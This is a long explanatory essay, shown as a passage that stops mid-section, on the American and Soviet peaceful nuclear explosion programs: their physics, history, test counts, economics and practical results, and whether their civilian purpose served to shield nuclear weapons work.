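# Peaceful nuclear explosions: how civilian benefits kept a dangerous program going, what ended it, and what this suggests for AI

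## What peaceful nuclear explosions were

A peaceful nuclear explosion (PNE) is a nuclear explosion that a government sets off for a stated civilian purpose, such as digging a canal, freeing natural gas from dense rock or surveying the earth's crust. The United States and the Soviet Union both ran PNE programs during the Cold War. The American program, Project Plowshare, began in 1957 and set off nuclear explosions from 1961 to 1973. The Soviet program, known as Program No. 7 or "Nuclear Explosions for the National Economy", set them off from 1965 to 1988 and grew to several times the size of Plowshare. India also called its first nuclear test, in 1974, a peaceful explosion.

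"Peaceful" refers only to the purpose. The explosives came from the laboratories that designed nuclear weapons, and they worked on the same principles.

### Fission, fusion and yield

In fission, a neutron splits a heavy nucleus of uranium or plutonium. The split releases energy and more neutrons, which split other nuclei. It also leaves mostly radioactive fragments called fission products, some of which stay dangerous for decades. In fusion, light nuclei join. That takes enormous heat, so a fusion (or thermonuclear) explosive contains a small fission explosive as its trigger.

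Civilian uses looked hopeless until fusion explosives arrived. In 1950 Fred Reines, a young physicist at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, considered digging canals and breaking up icebergs with fission explosives, and concluded that radioactivity would keep such uses "extremely limited in scope". Nordyke (1998), in *The Soviet Program for Peaceful Uses of Nuclear Explosions*, explains what changed. Fusion fuel consists of deuterium and lithium, which are relatively cheap, and burning it produces almost no long-lived radioactive material. For a given amount of energy, designers could hope to cut both the cost and the radioactivity about tenfold. (Milo Nordyke is a former official of the Livermore weapons laboratory, which led Plowshare. His history is the fullest one in English, and it comes from inside the field.)

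Even a "clean" explosive caused some contamination, because the trigger still made fission products and stray neutrons made the surrounding rock radioactive. Fusion also leaves tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen that mixes readily into natural gas. The Plowshare designers therefore worked toward two devices. For digging, they wanted as little fission as possible, and according to Nordyke they developed a design that would release fewer fission products into the air than a 20-ton fission explosion. For gas wells, they wanted very little tritium and a casing less than 200 mm across, slim enough to fit down a drill hole.

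An explosion's yield is the energy it releases, measured in kilotons (kt), each equal to a thousand tons of TNT. Soviet PNEs ranged from 0.01 to 140 kt, and most fell between 2 and 20 kt. For comparison, the bomb that destroyed Hiroshima had a yield of 15 kt.

### Cratering and contained explosions

The effect of an underground explosion depends heavily on its depth. In December 1967, the American test Gasbuggy set off a 29-kiloton explosion 1,292 m below ground in New Mexico, and the ground above stayed in place. A year later, Schooner, a 30-kiloton explosion at a depth of 111 m in Nevada, blew out a crater.

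Schooner was a cratering explosion, a shallow blast meant to throw out earth. The most famous American example is Sedan, fired in Nevada in July 1962. The U.S. Department of Energy's *United States Nuclear Tests, July 1945 through September 1992* (2015) reports that Sedan's 104 kt explosion, 635 feet (194 m) under desert soil, moved 12 million tons of earth and left a crater 1,280 feet (390 m) wide and 320 feet (98 m) deep. Cratering explosions also send radioactive gas and dust into the air, and the radioactive material that settles on land, water, crops and people is called fallout.

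Engineers choose the depth by a scaling rule. If the charge is too shallow, much of its energy goes into the air, and if it is too deep, the rock never breaks through the surface. To compare shots of different sizes, they use the scaled depth, which is the depth in meters divided by the yield in kilotons raised to the power 1/3.4. The first Soviet PNE, Chagan, had a yield of 140 kt at 178 m, a scaled depth of about 42. Soviet scientists thought this too shallow, and about 20 percent of the radioactivity escaped into the atmosphere. For their next cratering shot, Sary-Uzen, they put 1.1 kt at 48 m, a scaled depth of about 47, and 3.5 percent escaped. The two shots are hard to compare, because the yields differed more than a hundredfold and, as Nordyke adds, water in the rock at Chagan almost certainly increased the release.

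A contained explosion is deep enough that its radioactivity is meant to stay underground. The heat vaporizes and melts the nearby rock and opens a cavity. In most rock, the roof then falls in and the collapse spreads upward, leaving a tall column of rubble called a chimney. The Gasbuggy experiment created a chimney about 100 m high to speed up the flow of gas, which seeps into broken rock much faster than it moves through solid rock. Salt, however, can hold up a very large cavity without collapsing, so Soviet engineers used explosions in salt to make storage tanks for gas condensate, a light liquid that comes up with natural gas.

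That definition needs the words "meant to" because radioactive gas or dust can escape from an underground explosion. Engineers call this venting, and it happened at the first Plowshare shot, Gnome. The 3-kt explosion, in a New Mexico salt bed, was designed to contain itself. Pell (2023), in *“Peaceful” nuclear explosives?*, describes how several hundred officials, reporters and foreign guests watched a cloud come out of the shaft a few minutes after the explosion. The authorities had to close the exit road for a time, and workers washed down the cars.

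### From Atoms for Peace to the last Soviet shot

Talk of civilian nuclear explosions is older than either program. In November 1949, shortly after the first Soviet nuclear test, the Soviet delegate Andrei Vishinsky told the United Nations that his country was using atomic energy for "blowing up mountains, changing the course of rivers" and irrigating deserts. The Soviet Union had done none of these things, and its first civilian explosion came fifteen years later.

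In his Atoms for Peace speech to the UN General Assembly on 8 December 1953, President Dwight Eisenhower called for giving fissionable material to people who could turn it from military use to "the arts of peace". Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *The Plowshare Program* credits the speech with first raising the idea of non-military nuclear explosions. That can't be right, because Reines and Vishinsky had already raised it, and the passages usually quoted from the speech are about material, not explosions. The speech did make civilian nuclear technology a declared aim of American policy, and Congress wrote similar language into the Atomic Energy Act in 1954. A UN conference on peaceful uses of atomic energy followed in Geneva in 1955, with more than 2,500 participants, but none of its papers dealt with explosions.

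Then in 1956 Egypt seized the Suez Canal. The crisis led Harold Brown, a physicist at Livermore, to wonder whether nuclear explosives could dig a new sea-level canal. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory says that in the summer of 1956 Brown proposed a symposium on the idea, while the U.S. Department of Energy's *Plowshare Program*, an official history, credits Herbert York, then the laboratory's director, with proposing it that November. Scientists from the three American weapons laboratories met in secret at Livermore in February 1957 and heard about two dozen papers.

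That June the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) set up the program, Plowshare, in its Division of Military Application. The name comes from Isaiah 2:4, "they shall beat their swords into plowshares". The AEC built the country's nuclear weapons while also promoting civilian nuclear technology and regulating its safety. It kept the work on Plowshare secret at first because, according to the U.S. Department of Energy, peaceful devices and weapons were so similar in design that declassifying the peaceful designs would have exposed the weapon designs.

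In September 1957 Livermore fired Rainier, a 1.7-kt weapons test under a Nevada mesa and the first nuclear explosion that stayed contained underground. It gave the Plowshare scientists measurements of what such an explosion does to rock, where before they had only calculations, and the AEC enlarged the program and announced it publicly on 6 June 1958. But on 31 October 1958 the United States and the Soviet Union stopped nuclear testing under a voluntary moratorium. For almost three years the Plowshare staff planned a nuclear-dug harbor in Alaska, called Project Chariot, and practiced with chemical explosives, including 122 detonations in the Toboggan series to study how to blast a ditch.

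The Soviet Union resumed testing on 1 September 1961. The United States followed two weeks later and fired Gnome on 10 December. Through most of the 1960s Plowshare concentrated on excavation, above all on a possible replacement for the Panama Canal. The 1963 Limited Test Ban Treaty complicated this work, since it bans any explosion whose radioactive debris crosses a border. Natural gas then became the main hope, and government and industry ran three joint experiments in 1967, 1969 and 1973. The last of these, Rio Blanco in Colorado, used three 33-kt explosives in one hole on 17 May 1973 and was also the last American PNE. The program faded out over the next few years. The U.S. Department of Energy dates its end to fiscal year 1975, while Nordyke and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory both give 1977.

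The Soviet program started later. The Chagan explosion, on 15 January 1965, dug a reservoir in the bed of a river in Kazakhstan. Within two years, Soviet engineers had also used nuclear explosions to try to raise oil production and to seal a runaway gas well. India conducted its test on 18 May 1974, when the American program was winding down and the Soviet one was approaching its busiest years. The Soviet Union conducted its last PNE on 6 September 1988.

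### How many there were

Published totals disagree, mostly because their compilers drew the boundary of "peaceful" in different places.

The usual figure for the United States is 27 tests with 35 devices. Several devices fired together count as one test, as in Buggy, which set off five in a row to dig a trench. (The U.S. Department of Energy's 2015 list has 27 tests but 36 devices.) Nordyke counts 28 tests, of which 12 were field experiments and 16 were for developing devices. The department's older history has the same 12 field experiments but only 15 device tests. Both sources include nine tests of low-fission explosives for digging, one of a slim device for gas wells and one of a method for placing charges. They differ on tests for making very heavy elements, with five in Nordyke's count and four in the department's table. The missing test is almost certainly Hutch, which Nordyke describes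 as the last of that series and which the table omits. According to the 2015 list, several tests filed as "weapons related" also had to do with Plowshare explosives. Hutch was probably one of these tests, which could be classified either way.

Only 12 of the 28 American tests tried out a use or studied what an explosion does to the ground. The other 16 were for developing the explosives. Only four Plowshare shots took place outside the Nevada Test Site, and no American company adopted the technique.

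Nordyke counts 122 Soviet explosions with about 128 devices, and the seismologists' reference list *A Seismic Source Summary for Soviet Peaceful Nuclear Explosions* (1999) also has 122. The official Russian figure is 124 tests with 135 devices. Lamont-Doherty Earth Observatory's *General Summary of the Soviet Underground Nuclear Test (UNT) program* divides the 124 into 117 explosions around the country and seven at the Semipalatinsk weapons test site in Kazakhstan. Nordyke leaves out work at the test sites on special explosives and methods of placing them. He separately describes two experiments there, in 1971 and 1974, on driving radioactivity down a tunnel away from the blast. The seven Semipalatinsk explosions include shots in both years that fit his description, and these two probably account for the difference between 122 and 124.

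Other totals differ depending on which explosions they include. *Peaceful Nuclear Explosions in the Former Soviet Union, 1965–1988* (2001), a table from IRIS, a consortium of seismologists, begins with an oil-field shot in March 1965 and so leaves out Chagan. Atomic Archive's *Soviet Union's Nuclear Tests* gives 156. The Russian list separately records 31 tests at Semipalatinsk that checked industrial charges before use. Adding them to the 124 makes 155, which suggests that the total of 156 includes these tests.

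By any of these counts, the Soviet Union set off more than four times as many PNEs as the United States, and it used them differently. Nordyke lists about 13 applications, five of which went into industrial use. Of the 122 explosions he counts, 39 were for deep seismic sounding, in which geologists recorded the shock waves with distant instruments to map the crust and mantle. Another 25 made underground storage cavities. Twelve were meant to raise oil production, nine to raise gas production, and five to put out gas-well fires. Only ten were part of excavation projects, the use that had inspired both programs.

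### What the argument is about

Nuclear explosives are a dual-use technology, meaning they can serve both civilian and harmful or military ends. A benign-use justification defends developing a dangerous capability by pointing to its civilian benefits. Plowshare relied on this justification from the start, as did India's description of its test.

Governments can respond to such a justification with a use rule or a capability limit. A use rule allows the capability but restricts what people may do with it. For example, a ban on weapons tests that exempted canal digging would be a use rule, and someone would have to check that each exempted explosion really was for a canal. A capability limit restricts the capability itself, whatever the stated purpose. The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty of 1996 is a capability limit because it bans all nuclear explosions, including peaceful ones.

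There are three competing explanations for why the programs lasted as long as they did. Governments may have kept paying for the explosions because they did useful work or had a fair chance of doing it. The peaceful purpose may have protected weapons work by giving the laboratories a respectable reason to keep testing and an argument against a complete test ban. Or the laboratories, agencies and ministries involved may have kept the programs going because they had staff, budgets and reputations at stake.

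All three explanations could be partly true, but they differ on some points. The idea that peaceful explosions protected weapons work is much stronger if outsiders could not tell them from weapons tests, which negotiators argued about for decades. The idea that the benefits were real fits best if the American program ended because cheaper methods overtook it, but Plowshare also met determined public opposition, and the two causes are hard to separate. It is also unclear how far evidence about fallout influenced anyone's decisions. Soviet engineers kept setting off explosions for fifteen years after the Americans stopped, under many of the same treaties, so the treaties' effect is uncertain. These questions also matter for AI, because its developers now justify their work by pointing to benign uses.

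## The case that the benefits were real

The simplest of the three explanations is that the benefits were real, and the advocates of PNEs believed this. In the United States they included Edward Teller, a physicist who helped invent the hydrogen bomb and directed the Livermore laboratory around 1960, and his colleagues Harold Brown and Gerald Johnson. Glenn Seaborg, who became chairman of the AEC in 1961, was another advocate. In the Soviet Union, Efim Slavsky, the minister in charge of building nuclear weapons, ordered the Chagan explosion and was reportedly the first person to swim in the lake it made. Igor Morokhov, a senior atomic energy official, was still defending PNEs in treaty talks in 1977.

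Teller liked to sell the idea with jokes. Pell writes that when Teller visited Alaska in 1959 to promote a harbor dug with nuclear explosions, an Anchorage newspaper quoted him as saying, "If your mountain is not in the right place ..."

The serious argument for peaceful nuclear explosions was that they could relieve scarcity. In *Nuclear Explosions for Peaceful Purposes*, Berman and Hydeman (1961), two lawyers who had worked for the AEC, warned that a fast-growing world population would run short of fresh water, fuel and good ores. Nuclear explosions might open up supplies that nobody could otherwise reach. For example, the Athabasca tar sands in Canada held an estimated 600 billion barrels of oil, twice the known recoverable reserves of the rest of the world. The oil was too thick to pump, but the heat of an explosion might thin it enough to flow. Berman and Hydeman also thought explosions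 suited poor countries better than reactors did, because a harbor dug with explosions would need no nuclear experts once it was finished, whereas a reactor needs expert staff for as long as it runs.

The AEC hired two economists, Oskar Morgenstern (a founder of game theory) and Heiss, to appraise these ideas. Their *General Report on the Economics of the Peaceful Uses of Underground Nuclear Explosions* divided the proposals into jobs that nuclear explosives would make cheaper and faster and jobs that were impossible without them. They expected the public's fear to fade, as it had with dynamite and the railroads. They also wrote that twenty years of nuclear explosions had caused no known accidents "of any kind whatsoever", which was false. In 1963 Johnson himself had described the American test at Bikini on 1 March 1954, whose fallout reached inhabited atolls 100 miles away and gave the 64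 people on Rongelap an estimated 175 roentgens of radiation before they left.

### Why bigger explosions were cheaper

The economic argument starts from the fact that most of the price of a fusion explosive was fixed, whatever its size. The fission trigger needs enriched uranium or plutonium, which are very expensive, but Berman and Hydeman point out that the same trigger can set off a small fusion charge or a large one. To get more yield, a designer mostly adds fusion fuel, which Morgenstern and Heiss put at $100 per kiloton.

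The AEC published prices so that companies could do their own sums. In *Industrial Development*, a paper from Plowshare's early years, it quoted about $500,000 for a fission device of a few kilotons and about $1 million for a mostly fusion device of up to 5 megatons (5,000 kt). In May 1964 it announced lower projected charges of $350,000 for 10 kt and $600,000 for 2 megatons, so that 200 times the energy cost only 1.7 times as much. To fill in the sizes between, Morgenstern and Heiss used the formula

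C = 241,300 + 108,700 log₁₀ W

where C is the charge in dollars and W is the yield in kilotons. Each tenfold increase in yield adds $108,700. The table below uses their formula for 1 and 100 kt and the AEC's own figures for the other two sizes. For comparison, it prices the same tonnage of ammonium nitrate and fuel oil, the cheapest chemical explosive, at 3.6 cents a pound.

| Yield | Nuclear charge | Nuclear charge per ton | Chemical explosive |
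|---|---|---|---|
| 1 kt | $241,000 | $241 | $72,000 |
| 10 kt | $350,000 | $35 | $720,000 |
| 100 kt | $459,000 | $4.59 | $7.2 million |
| 2,000 kt | $600,000 | $0.30 | $144 million |

At 1 kt, chemical explosives are much cheaper than nuclear ones. The two cost the same somewhere between 3 and 5 kt, depending on the price of the chemical explosives. At 10 kt, chemical explosives cost twice as much as nuclear ones, and at 2 megatons they cost 240 times as much.

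The AEC based its price on a future in which it would make such explosives in quantity. The price covered the explosive, arming and firing, but not safety studies, drilling, transport or placing the device. These omissions matter a lot for small explosives. For Project Ketch, a proposed gas store in Pennsylvania, the planners budgeted $390,000 for a 24-kt explosive, $400,000 for safety studies and precautions, and $175,000 to prepare the site and drill the hole. Still, nobody could lower 24,000 tons of chemical explosive down a drill hole, so the price comparison is less relevant for deep work.

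Large nuclear explosions were expected to move earth far more cheaply than ordinary methods. In *Excavation with Nuclear Explosives* (1963), Johnson estimated that the whole job, including drilling and operations, would cost $5.25 per cubic yard of earth for a 1-kt crater and only 4 cents for a 1-megaton crater. He admitted that these figures were already out of date, because the 100-kt Sedan explosion had moved 6.7 million cubic yards instead of the estimated 12 million, and all the predicted volumes had to be halved. He thought this made little economic difference, and the arithmetic supports him. At his price of about $2 million for a 100-kt shot, Sedan's crater works out at 31 cents per cubic yard, compared with the $2 he had assumed for ordinary methods in testimony to Congress in 1960.

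The AEC, under Seaborg, was bolder. It wrote in its annual report to Congress for 1963 that work at the Sedan crater had "conclusively proved" that thermonuclear explosives could safely do large-scale earth moving. Sedan was a single shot in dry desert soil, and its cloud rose to about 15,000 feet when the planners had expected 4,000. Johnson concluded from the unexpected height that only more full-scale experiments could give reliable numbers.

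The big savings in the economic argument came only with big explosions, which shake buildings over a wide area. When Morgenstern and Heiss compared routes for a new canal across Central America, they found that the two that looked cheapest needed single charges that might well exceed safety limits. Most Soviet PNEs were so small that nuclear explosives had only a modest price advantage or none. If those explosions were worthwhile, it was because a nuclear device could put a great deal of energy into one spot deep underground, not because fusion fuel was cheap.

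### Reines's objection and the low-fission explosives

Reines made the earliest reply to the advocates in a pessimistic article, "Are There Peaceful Engineering Uses of Atomic Explosives?", published in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in June 1950. Besides canals and icebergs, he considered melting the polar icecap and mining. He had only fission explosives in mind, since the United States did not test a fusion device until 1952.

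The weapons laboratories tried to answer him by designing devices that got as little of their yield from fission as possible. In 1960 Teller told Congress he had "quite a bit of hope" that worry about radioactivity might disappear completely. Designers could also surround the device with boron, which absorbs stray neutrons, and deeper burial would trap more of the remaining radioactivity.

The absolute amount of fission is a more useful measure than the percentage, though. The AEC's early price list offered a device of up to 5 megatons with 5 percent of its energy from fission. At full size, that is 250 kt of fission, more than sixteen times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. American designers made real progress in reducing the absolute amount. Sedan got somewhat less than 30 percent of its 104 kt from fission. After nine more tests, the last in 1970, the designers had a digging device that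 Nordyke says would release less fission product than a 20-ton fission explosion produces. That figure depends on burial as well as on the device, because it counts only what escapes. If a tenth of the fission products escaped, for example, the device could have a fission yield of up to 200 tons.

Soviet designers also cut the fission yield of their digging explosives, from 5 to 7 kt in the trigger at Chagan to about 0.3 kt in the 1970s. In the Taiga test of February 1971, they fired three low-fission devices of 15 kt each in a row. The test produced as little as a tenth of Chagan's fission-product radioactivity, but the United States and Sweden detected the debris and protested.

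The new explosives weakened Reines's objection to digging but did not remove it. A few days after Chagan, the radiation on the lip of the crater came mostly from cobalt-60. This forms when neutrons strike ordinary cobalt, rather than by fission, and fusion releases plenty of neutrons. Contained explosions answered the objection better, and they make up 112 of the 122 Soviet explosions that Nordyke counts.

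### What the Soviet explosions achieved

Any judgment about whether the benefits were real depends heavily on Nordyke's history, and he was not a neutral observer. He had worked on Plowshare at Livermore, and he wrote the history partly under the laboratory's contract with the Department of Energy. In Science Friday's *The Next Big Engineering Tool Of The 1960s* (2017), he recalls watching the Sedan explosion in Nevada, and the historian Audra Wolfe suggests that people who had spent their lives building nuclear weapons found it "really compelling" to think the weapons could do good. Many of Nordyke's figures come from MinAtom, the Russian ministry that inherited the Soviet program. But he reports failures in detail and often says when the Russians have published nothing to back up a reported success.

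**Seismic surveys.** The largest use was deep seismic sounding, with 39 explosions between 1971 and 1988. Geologists set out hundreds of portable seismometers in lines 1,500 to 4,000 km long, flying many of them in by helicopter. The PNE teams then set off three or four explosions along each line, typically 500 to 900 km apart. In the 1960s the Ministry of Geology had used chemical explosives for such surveys and could see 30 to 40 km down. Nuclear explosions let it see 200 to 300 km down. MinAtom says the data helped confirm about twenty gas deposits in Siberia. Nordyke thinks the main value will probably be scientific, which seems right, because drillers find gas in the top few kilometers of the crust and have little use for data on the mantle.

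**Storage cavities.** Another 25 explosions made underground storage tanks in salt. The heat melts the cavity walls, and within minutes the molten salt runs to the bottom, carries most of the radioactive debris with it and hardens. The gas industry wanted these tanks because the condensate from its new fields contained hydrogen sulfide, which corrodes ordinary metal and makes surface storage very expensive. A 15-kt explosion near Orenburg in 1971 made a cavity of 50,000 cubic meters. The gas plant there used it and a smaller cavity nearby from 1974 until 1993, when it paused to repair and decontaminate the site.

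The largest storage project, Vega, went badly. Between 1980 and 1984 the program set off 15 explosions in salt near Astrakhan. The operators filled seven cavities with condensate, put waste in two and kept six empty in reserve. In 1987 they noticed that the empty cavities were shrinking, because nothing inside pushed back against the pressure of the surrounding salt. Some lost up to 40 percent of their volume. Five of the six filled with water, and the operators abandoned all six. At Azgir, an experimental site north of the Caspian Sea, one cavity collapsed all the way to the surface and five of the other nine flooded. Almost half of the salt cavities at Vega and Azgir failed.

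Flooding takes away storage space and can also contaminate whatever the operators store in a cavity, because the water dissolves the radioactive salt at the bottom. Nordyke cites a report that radioactive water from Vega had begun to reach the surface. Even so, the Vega cavities reportedly let the Astrakhan plant start production much earlier than ordinary storage would have allowed.

Twelve explosions were meant to raise oil output by cracking the rock. The first project, Butane, used three explosions in 1965 and raised production about 40 percent above the earlier forecast. Reported gains from the three oil projects that used several explosions were 40 to 80 percent over 10 to 20 years. Nine explosions were used for natural gas, with the best results in a Siberian field where only four of forty exploratory holes had looked commercial. One existing hole there went from at most 5,000 cubic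 meters of gas a day to more than 100,000 after a 15-kiloton explosion 120 meters away.

These are good numbers, but Soviet industry never adopted the method on a large scale. At Grifon, an oil field near Perm, two explosions in 1969 raised production by more than half. Drilling into the blast zone then brought radioactive water to the surface. By 1978 cesium-137 and strontium-90 had appeared in nearby wells, and over the next ten years the contamination spread to about 65 wells. Refineries in the region refused the oil. Nordyke thinks the decisive problem was that the method would have needed a great many explosions to matter nationally, and the public did not want even slightly radioactive fuel. American companies had met the same resistance in their gas tests.

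The most dramatic success was sealing a runaway gas well at Urtabulak in Uzbekistan. Drillers lost control of the well in December 1963, and for almost three years it burned more than 12 million cubic meters of gas a day, enough to supply a city the size of St. Petersburg. Engineers drilled a slanting hole that passed about 35 m from the well at a depth of roughly 1,500 m, and on 30 September 1966 they set off a 30-kt nuclear explosive in it. The blast squeezed the surrounding rock and closed the well, and the flame went out 23 seconds later. The method sealed three more wells in 1968 and 1972. A fifth attempt, in northern Russia in 1981, used 37.6 kt and failed, perhaps because the engineers did not know exactly where the runaway well was.

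Two nuclear explosions, in 1973 and 1974, made deep wells for industrial waste. Solid particles in the waste quickly clog an ordinary disposal well, but the column of rubble left by a nuclear explosion contains tens of thousands of cubic meters of empty space where they can settle. By 1993 one of the wells had taken more than 23 million cubic meters of waste from a soda factory, and monitoring had found no waste in the water layers above. Nordyke rates this use of explosions as highly successful and finds it curious that nobody repeated it.

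The remaining applications had few known benefits. The Chagan reservoir still supplied water for cattle in the 1990s. Engineers spoke of a need for more than 50 like it, but after 1965 they dug only three experimental craters, which nobody used. Two explosions in a phosphate mine on the Kola peninsula broke up more than 1.5 million tons of ore. Miners removed 396,000 tons of it, but in 1994 that ore still couldn't be taken to the refinery because nobody had built a road. A 1979 explosion in a Ukrainian coal mine was meant to prevent sudden bursts of gas and rock. The official results were good, but the mine's director later said there had been essentially no positive effect. Thirteen explosions were for making heavy elements and related cavity work, and MinAtom has not said what they produced.

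Five applications went into industrial use, but Nordyke calls only two of them widespread, the seismic surveys and the storage cavities. Those two account for more than half of all the explosions. His table of sponsors is also good evidence that people outside the weapons complex wanted the explosions. Civilian ministries, including those for geology, gas and oil, sponsored 95 of the 122 without the weapons ministry. This is weaker evidence than a market test, because a Soviet ministry spending a planned budget did not take the risk that a private company takes, but Plowshare never attracted comparable sponsorship.

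American supporters knew only part of this at the time. Livermore's *Review of Soviet data on the peaceful uses of nuclear explosions* (1973) covered 14 explosions that Soviet scientists had described in public. Instruments had also detected many unexplained shocks far from the weapons test sites. The laboratory concluded from these that the Soviet program "must be approaching a routine industrial technology in some areas", which turned out to be about right for the seismic surveys.

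### Whether other methods would have done

Alexei Yablokov, a Russian biologist and critic of the program, argued that every application had a non-nuclear alternative. Supporters reply that the explosions saved the Soviet Union billions of rubles. Yablokov's claim is hard to refute if any alternative counts, however slow or expensive, so the more useful questions are what each alternative would have cost and whether Soviet engineers had it.

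American estimates suggest that nuclear cavities were nearly competitive with ordinary gas storage. Morgenstern and Heiss compared a 24-kt nuclear cavity with seven ordinary underground gas stores owned by one company. The nuclear store would have cost 50 cents a year for each thousand cubic feet of gas that passed through it, while the ordinary ones cost 15 to 38 cents. The nuclear store would have been much better at delivering gas quickly on the coldest days, and a larger explosion would have lowered its cost. The ordinary stores also used old gas fields and similar rock formations, which some regions lacked. Corrosive condensate was harder to store, and the alternative to a nuclear cavity was expensive metal tanks.

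Nordyke concedes that techniques available in the United States might have closed the runaway wells, though Soviet engineers had tried their own methods at Urtabulak for almost three years. No other known method could dispose of the refinery waste that went into the second waste well, but the planners saw the waste wells as a temporary measure until factories could treat their waste properly. In both cases the explosion made up for something Soviet industry lacked, and its advantage would have shrunk as ordinary technology improved. The deep seismic surveys are the best counterexample to Yablokov, since earlier chemical explosions had reached only a fraction of the depth.

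James Schlesinger, who joined the AEC in 1971, raised a more serious objection, which Nordyke calls the fundamental problem with PNEs. PNEs would matter economically only if a country used them widely, which would leave radioactive material under a large number of sites with people living nearby. This is a form of Reines's objection that better explosives can't fully resolve. Russia already has more than 100 such sites, and somebody will have to restrict and monitor them forever. None of the savings that Soviet officials reported for individual projects seems to include that cost.

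The benefits were real enough to explain a good part of the Soviet program, especially the surveys and storage projects that filled its later years. They explain much less of Plowshare, the American program, which never reached industrial use. American officials could point to cheap energy per ton, some promising craters and, later, the Soviet example, so at best they kept going for twenty years because they expected benefits.

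## The case that the peaceful purpose protected weapons work

Critics of PNEs have long argued, in several senses, that the peaceful purpose protected weapons work. A government might test a weapon and call it a civilian experiment. The laboratories might test weapons openly but cite canals and gas wells to argue against a test ban. Or officials might hope that useful explosions would make people less afraid of nuclear weapons.

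### What officials said

The earliest document is Vishinsky's 1949 speech to the United Nations about blowing up mountains. Nordyke writes that Vishinsky was justifying the Soviet effort to build nuclear weapons. In the same passage, Vishinsky denied that his country was using atomic energy to stockpile bombs. The Soviet Union therefore cited peaceful uses to justify nuclear explosions when it had a weapons program and no civilian one. But the speech is poor evidence about the actual peaceful nuclear explosion program, which began under different leaders.

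In September 1958, after Gerald Johnson of Livermore presented Plowshare's results at a UN conference in Geneva, the chief Soviet delegate, Vasily Emelyanov, responded with an angry press conference. He said the Americans wanted peaceful nuclear explosions "as a 'cover' to evade suspension of bomb tests" and that their aims were only political. He also disowned earlier Soviet enthusiasm for the idea. (Around 1956 the Soviet engineer G. I. Pokrovskiy had written that the time was ripe for experiments.) Emelyanov was not a neutral witness, since his government had announced a halt to its own tests that March and wanted the Americans to stop too. He also had no access to American files.

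The most quoted statement is attributed to Lewis Strauss, who chaired the US AEC until June 1958. He supposedly said that Plowshare would highlight peaceful uses and so make world opinion "more favorable to weapons development and tests". Writers who repeat this usually cite page 529 of *Atoms for Peace and War* (1989), the official history by Richard Hewlett and Jack Holl. They don't usually identify a primary source, such as a speech, letter or minute, so the words could be Strauss's own, a staff member's or a paraphrase.

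According to a manuscript of the same history, *Official History of the USAEC 1950-60*, Strauss met the AEC's advisers on biology and medicine in June 1957 and reflected a consensus among the commissioners that fallout was a public relations problem rather than a matter of health or science. Someone with that view could well have hoped that Plowshare would help. The manuscript also traces what Strauss and the Livermore scientists told the president, which is better evidence than the disputed quotation.

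### The campaign against a test ban

In the spring of 1957 a test ban looked possible. Eisenhower approved a new disarmament policy on 25 May, and by midsummer 64 percent of Americans favored stopping tests if other countries did the same. The weapons laboratories were alarmed. On 24 June Strauss and three Livermore scientists, Ernest Lawrence, Edward Teller and Mark Mills, met with the president for forty minutes and told him a ban would prevent the United States from developing "clean" weapons, which would get little of their energy from fission and cause little fallout. Lawrence said failing to develop them could be a crime against humanity. Teller then described how nuclear explosions could be used for peaceful purposes. The AEC set up Plowshare that month.

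A clean bomb and a digging explosive both need a small fission trigger and a large share of fusion, so a ban that stopped work on one would also stop work on the other. As Eisenhower recalled the argument, the most promising peaceful uses of atomic science depended on developing and testing a clean weapon. The history concludes that the visiting scientists temporarily shook his commitment to a ban. He complained to John Foster Dulles, his secretary of state, that they made it "look like a crime to ban tests". The scientists had hoped he would rule out a ban, but at his next two news conferences he only praised clean bombs and peaceful explosives.

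David Lilienthal, a former AEC chairman, read about the meeting in the newspapers and was disgusted. He wrote in his journal that the same people had once insisted that the hydrogen bomb, "big as all hell", would save the country, and that they were promoting small, clean weapons now that disarmament threatened the laboratories.

A year later, formal advice on weapons testing treated peaceful explosions as a matter of national security. In May 1958 the AEC asked its General Advisory Committee, a panel of senior scientists, how well the weapons program could continue if all tests had to be underground. Teller, then a member, urged the panel to leave room for peaceful explosives and for warheads to shoot down missiles. The committee agreed to confine tests underground, except for a few peaceful "ditch-digger" shots and anti-missile tests. It unanimously warned that any tighter restriction would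 seriously endanger the security of the United States.

This is the best documentary support for the critics, but Teller's remarks three weeks later complicate it. On 28 May he told the commissioners that underground tests could supply nearly all the information Livermore needed, except about weapons effects and anti-missile systems. He also said that giving up atmospheric tests would hamper the development of peaceful explosives. His colleague Duane Sewell expected underground testing to be faster and cheaper, because designers would no longer have to wait for good weather or an annual test series. If they were right, weapons designers had little need for the ditch-digger exemption, which would mainly have benefited Plowshare itself.

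Peaceful explosions could still be useful as an argument against a complete ban, but that argument failed in 1958. Eisenhower would not accept underground testing as a substitute for a ban, and the moratorium that autumn stopped Plowshare shots along with weapons tests. NNSS (2023), published by the organization that runs the Nevada test site today, lists projects Teller had planned by then, all of which had to wait. They included two harbors in Alaska, a canal across the Alaska Peninsula and a channel through a Pacific reef. The United States fired no PNEs during the moratorium, although that was the obvious time to test weapons under a peaceful label if it had wanted to.

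When testing resumed in September 1961, Plowshare was again part of the public discussion. President Kennedy had ordered tests "in the laboratory and underground with no fall-out". The next month, *Physics Today* published *Plowshare* (Lombard, 1961), an article by a Livermore scientist. The editors' own introduction presented the article as a discussion of forms that the new testing might take, which made peaceful explosions look like a natural part of the return to testing. But the government had already resumed weapons tests openly.

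In *More on nuclear treaties*, Gilinsky (2024) recalls a briefing that Livermore's director gave to a group of young scientists in 1964. The director confided that the real reason for Plowshare was public opinion, not economics. Making the public more comfortable with nuclear explosives would make it easier for a president to release nuclear weapons in a war. This is close to what Strauss supposedly said. Gilinsky was in the room, but he wrote down his account sixty years later, and no document from 1964 backs it up. The director may also have been telling a defense-minded audience what it wanted to hear.

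### Device tests, salt cavities and Mangyshlak

Critics also rely on indirect evidence, starting with the fact that 16 of the 28 Plowshare tests Nordyke counts were for developing explosives. The Soviet proportion was much lower, about one in five. Norris and Cochran, in *Nuclear Weapons Tests and Peaceful Nuclear Explosions*, count 124 Soviet PNEs and another 32 tests to develop the devices for them. This difference has an innocent explanation. Soviet ministries went on to use the explosives dozens of times, while Plowshare never reached industrial use, and a program that stops early will have spent most of its tests on development.

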